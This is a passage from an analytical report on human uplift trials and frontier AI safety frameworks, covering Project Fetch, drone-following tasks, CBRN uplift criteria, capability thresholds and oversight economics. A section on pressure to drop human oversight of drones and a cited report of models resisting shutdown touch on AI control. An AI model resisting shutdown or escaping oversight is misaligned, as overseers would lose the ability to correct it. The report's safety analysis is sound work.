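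Wrong advice does more harm when feedback is slow. Someone answering a question on a computer can check one model's answer against another's within a minute, but someone in a laboratory may not learn for days that a step has failed, and even then may not know which advice was wrong. Consistent with this, between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

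These explanations are compatible, and the existing trials cannot show how much each contributes. In a better test, researchers would have the same people write a plan and then carry it out, and would give a good plan to half of those whose own plans were bad.

### No laboratory trial yet with 2026 models

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a hands-on trial with 2026 models. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models. If wrong advice was a major reason for the small uplift, a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger one, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill.

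OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark tests a skill the 2025 participants badly needed, working out from a messy result what had gone wrong, but it involves no novices and has no control arm.

### What carries over to robots

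Programming a robot differs from laboratory work in two ways that should make a model more helpful. The first is that feedback is faster. If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, someone who can make one attempt a week has a 57% chance of succeeding within eight weeks. Someone who can rerun a program every five minutes can make 48 attempts in a four-hour session and has a 99% chance of succeeding that day. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, but fast feedback also lets people learn more from each failure.

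The second difference is that a model can do some of the robot programming itself. It can write the code that connects to a robot's camera, run it, read the error message and try again, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in 2026. In the laboratory trial, the model could not do the physical work, so a beginner had to carry out every instruction and could misunderstand it or do it badly. The small uplift in that trial is therefore poor evidence that models will give novices little help with robots.

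The laboratory result is more relevant to the physical work in robotics than to the programming. This work includes assembling a machine, finding a loose cable and noticing that a wheel is slipping, and a model's help with it depends on what the person sees and reports. Project Fetch tested little of this work because its robots came ready to walk. A trial in which novices built a robot from parts would be closer to the biology trials, and might show a smaller uplift than a trial in which they only programmed it.

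Automation could also make laboratory work more like programming. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not apply when people combine language models with laboratory automation. If a model can operate the equipment through software, as Claude did when it aligned a laser, a beginner does fewer steps by hand and the model can correct more of its own mistakes.

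## Dual use and capability thresholds

After running an uplift trial for safety reasons, a developer has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' published policies for such decisions. The policies commonly set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

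A ratio such as "twice as fast" isn't enough to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. The developer also has to specify whose abilities matter, what those people could do without the model, and how large a gain would be worrying. It should fix the decision rule before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose a rule that allows the release. In Project Fetch, Anthropic specified the people (software professionals new to robots) and the baseline (internet search). It didn't specify how large a speed-up would require action, and had little reason to, since the work with a robot dog and a beach ball was harmless.

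### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, with or without a model. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and participants with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the Opus 4 result as statistically significant and the Sonnet 4 result as not.

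The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds that the standard ASL-2 protections sufficed, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the stronger ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons-related help, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic based these decisions on several tests, not only on the trial that produced the figure of 2.53.

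The burden of proof can matter more than the estimate, especially when a trial is small. Suppose a trial estimates a 2.5-fold gain, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.6, and a company is worried about fivefold gains. The trial neither shows nor rules out a gain that large. The company would add protections if it had to show that its model is safe, but not if it acted only on proof of danger.

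The estimates also vary between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 from an earlier acquisition trial, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the Opus 4 trial, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.5 and not significant. Different participants or grading could explain the difference, but Anthropic published no sample size for either trial. A company with a threshold of two would have reached opposite conclusions from the two trials.

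### Amazon's criteria for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues wrote a more explicit rule for Amazon. They applied it to an unreleased model in a study with 527 participants, who wrote chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans.

The rule defines a non-expert by a minimum and a maximum level of training. In three of the domains, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant science but could not have completed a major or minor in it. The nuclear domain had no minimum and allowed at most two relevant courses. A similar rule for robots might require one programming course and exclude anyone who had studied robotics. The Project Fetch volunteers would probably meet both conditions, but a limit on programming experience would exclude most of them.

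Gupta and colleagues measured the model's effect on creating a plan and on revising one. For creating, they compared plans written with the model from the start to those of people who had only the internet. For revising, they had another group write plans without the model on one day and improve them with it on the next. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions, so a trial of only one kind of help would have been misleading.

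However, the revision estimate may include some improvement that came from having more time, because no control group revised its plans on the second day with the internet alone.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate graded each plan, without knowing whether the writer had used the model. If their scores differed widely, another expert joined them. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if, on at least one measure, the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. The gain had to meet both conditions when writers created plans and also when they revised them.

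Requiring both gains reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting the effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

Amazon confirmed material uplift in one of the four domains, the radiological. It then trained the model to resist the relevant requests, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The revised model no longer exceeded the criteria. No one carried out the plans, so the grades are still experts' predictions.

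The study also shows why impressive output is poor evidence of uplift. Experts rated 19% to 69% of the model's sampled instruction as at least expert level, depending on the domain. Every domain exceeded Amazon's 10% cut-off, but in three domains users did not produce materially better plans. Likewise, a roboticist's high opinion of a model's code does not show that a beginner can do more with it.

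Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, says the company cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This approach can adapt to new evidence, but it gives a company more room to argue for releasing a model, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good risk assessment. A written rule is easier for outsiders to check, and a company can still add an argument when the rule produces a strange result.

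### Robots in the current frameworks

None of the three leading developers appears to have a threshold for controlling robots or other hardware.

| Developer | Latest published version identified | Main risk areas | Place of robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.3, May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | An example of a field in which automated research could be dangerous |
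| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No category |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | No apparent category |

Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. But for now it evaluates only AI research, which it considers better suited to current models and easier to assess. In the February version, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

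The company has since amended the policy three times. Its version history lists a clearer definition of the AI research threshold and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but no new threshold for hardware (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds research categories, which could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. These include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological risks, but not robotics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

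These categories may change. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Some thresholds do not depend on uplift. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. If OpenAI wrote a similar threshold for robots, a test of the model alone, such as Drone-Bench, would be more relevant than a trial with novices.

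Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, and in April the company added "tracked capability levels" for certain domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind also uses studies with human participants to test for harmful manipulation, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Similar studies could inform a hardware threshold if the company adopted one.

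The gap exists partly because these frameworks are meant for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's covers existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, for example, and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Someone who stalks a neighbour with a drone does serious harm, but not on that scale. The lack of a threshold therefore does not mean that a company considers robots safe or permits their abuse.

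### Robotics and automated AI research

In its account of Project Fetch, Anthropic argued that robotics should be tracked alongside automated AI research. If models began to do AI research by themselves, later models could improve quickly and unpredictably. Based on Project Fetch, the company thought that models' abilities with robots and other hardware might then improve abruptly.

Anthropic's condition for monitoring robotics was that its models approach the research threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The condition for monitoring had therefore probably been met.

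The original trial provides little support for the forecast of abrupt improvement. It tested people with one model on one day, and one measurement can't show a rate of change. The 2026 rerun is better evidence, because Opus 4.7 quickly completed tasks that Opus 4.1 had failed to complete on its own, and Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the model's robotics skills. If general progress in AI carries over to robots, faster general progress could also lead to faster progress in robotics.

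The evidence covers only the use of finished hardware. Faster AI research might produce better robot software within weeks without speeding up motor manufacturing or the testing of new machines.

Project Fetch tested beginners, while Anthropic's research threshold concerns the work of large, top-tier teams. A model could help beginners a lot by explaining how to connect to a robot without helping the engineers who built it. To find out whether a model speeds up robotics research, Anthropic would need a trial with experienced roboticists working on new problems, probably over months.

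Project Fetch's design fits a misuse threshold better. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The trial tested similar help with a harmless task.

Project Fetch therefore supports regular testing of hardware skills, which takes little effort compared with the consequences of being surprised. It does not show that those skills will rise in step with a model's ability to do AI research. Tracking sub-tasks separately would help, since Anthropic found that what looks like a sudden jump on a whole drone task can be gradual progress on its parts.

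### From fetching a ball to following a person

Anthropic described robotic fetch as neither especially practical nor especially concerning, and for Project Pilot it chose a task with clearer uses and dangers. A drone that can find a particular person from a photograph could locate a lost hiker or a disaster survivor. An abusive former partner or a police force that exceeds its authority could use the same program.

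The code may be identical in all of these cases, but they differ in who flies the drone, whether the person in the photograph would agree, and what happens once the drone finds them. A capability test doesn't measure these differences. A high score shows that rescue teams and stalkers could both benefit, but not which group will use the model more or how much harm will result.

Refusing all requests for help making drones follow people would hinder rescuers, while accepting them all would leave the people being followed unprotected. A developer could give verified rescue organisations wider access, as Anthropic already does by exempting trusted users from some of its biology filters. This is harder for drones because "keep the person in the centre of the picture" is also an ordinary request from someone filming a bicycle race.

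### When oversight looks like a cost

One safeguard is to have a person check each flight, but Anthropic argues that this will become harder to maintain as models improve. While a model often fails, human oversight saves money by preventing expensive mistakes. Once a model reliably matches people working with AI, the company expects "real pressure to treat human oversight as a cost rather than a safeguard".

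As a hypothetical example, if a crash costs $500 and one flight in ten would crash, a checker who catches every mistake saves an average of $50 per flight. If the crash rate falls to one in a thousand, the same checker saves an average of 50 cents per flight, so an operator who pays the checker a dollar per flight would lose money.

This calculation includes only the operator's costs. It omits the harm to a person whom the drone follows by mistake, who loses privacy and may be frightened or hurt. Anthropic therefore argues that efficiency alone should not govern decisions that affect physical security and privacy.

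Its evidence for the prediction is an analogy with programming. At first, people manually approved almost every action a coding agent took, but within months they trusted agents with long tasks and little intervention. Drone operators may be slower to hand over control because a collision, unlike most bad code edits, can't be undone. But supervision can fail before anyone formally removes it. In the robot-arm study by Kim and colleagues, a participant admitted applying safety fixes without really examining them.

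The drone tests do not establish that it is time to reduce oversight. None of the 15 models in Anthropic's account passed all five parts of Drone-Bench, but Bloj later reported that GPT-6 Astra had. If that report is right, economic pressure to remove the checker may already be growing. However, the test involved slow flight in one office, and its baseline represents reasonable effort by AI specialists, not a safety standard. Even ten successful flights in a row would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

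Oversight by the operator also protects mainly against accidents. If the operator wants to stalk somebody, their oversight makes the drone more dangerous, because they can correct its mistakes. Preventing misuse requires controls that the operator can't switch off, such as monitoring by the developer or restrictions on access.

### Measuring harmful uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that trials should directly measure harmful uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. They doubt that results from harmless tasks carry over to harmful ones. Most studies of people working with AI estimate the average benefit to typical users, but a safety decision may depend on the greatest benefit to a determined attacker. The Project Fetch volunteers had a clear goal and did not need to conceal what they were doing.

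Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, because it also gave Opus 4.1 the robot tasks without a team. Their measure of uplift is a ratio:

U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

By this measure, the 2024 biology studies gave ratios of 0.94 for RAND and 1.15 for OpenAI. A ratio is easy to understand and compare, but it doesn't show the starting rate. A rise in the success rate from 2% to 5% gives the same ratio, 2.5, as a rise from 30% to 75%, although the second adds far more successful users. Researchers should therefore publish both success rates along with the ratio.

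If nobody succeeds without the model, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can easily be a false alarm. In Project Fetch, only the assisted team detected the ball, so the uplift on that task was infinite, but the unassisted team might have succeeded with a few more hours.

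They also want safety researchers to worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, to give trials a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and to publish results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. By contrast, the 2026 guidelines for trials set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims. That suits someone announcing that AI makes people more productive, but a company choosing a precaution has more reason to tolerate false alarms. Higher sensitivity requires larger trials, though. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, detecting a twofold speed-up with robots would take about 20 teams per arm instead of 12.

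Researchers can't ethically let volunteers carry out an attack, so trials of the most dangerous tasks can only measure uplift indirectly, using a safer substitute, or proxy. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as the expertise and tools they require, then checking whether uplift on a proxy predicts uplift on similar tasks.

Their suggested standards for a proxy are lenient. In the main text, a proxy would have to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on related tasks. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which means explaining only about 6% of the variation. The check also requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which they cannot do for the worst harms. They can validate proxies against moderately sensitive tasks, but then have to assume that the relationship holds for more dangerous ones.

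Robots sometimes make direct measurement easier. Novices could try, with or without a model's help, to program a drone to find a consenting volunteer in a closed building. A stalker would face the same task, but without the target's consent. An ethics committee could review the plan, and the researchers could withhold the working programs.

Researchers would need to choose the baseline carefully, because many consumer drones can already follow a person whom the operator selects on a screen. A model might help little with following someone and much more with finding a particular individual in another room. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, so the size of this harmful uplift is unknown. The ball-fetching task is still useful for working out how to run the trial, but it can't measure that uplift.

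### Null results and large speed-ups

A trial that finds no uplift on one task does not rule out uplift on others. If Amazon had tested only biology, it would have found no material uplift and missed the radiological result.

A null result may also be too imprecise to be reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. If a company worries about fivefold gains, the whole confidence interval must lie below five. Project Fetch would not pass this test, because its interval reached about ten under the earlier assumption about how much teams vary.

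A large speed-up on a harmless task can overstate how much AI would shorten a whole project. Opus 4.7 was 37.7 times as fast as the control team on four programming tasks. If programming took 10 days of a 100-day project, that speed-up would shorten the project only to about 90 days, because the other steps, such as getting the equipment and making it work reliably in the field, would take as long as before.

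The same model could matter much more to someone who can't program at all, because they might not be able to complete the project without it. A threshold for misuse should therefore depend mainly on the share of the relevant group that succeeds with and without the model, and secondarily on how fast they are. The figure of 37.7 measures neither success rate, since the model worked alone and its task was harmless.

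### What the law requires

The companies' thresholds are largely voluntary, but governments have begun to regulate the evaluations they rely on. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European duty applies to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but developers who follow it should also look for other systemic risks. It lists human uplift studies as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing, so a developer can comply without running one.

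None of the three laws specifically requires a trial of novices programming robots, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that chose to include a hardware threshold in that framework would have a legal duty in California to follow it.
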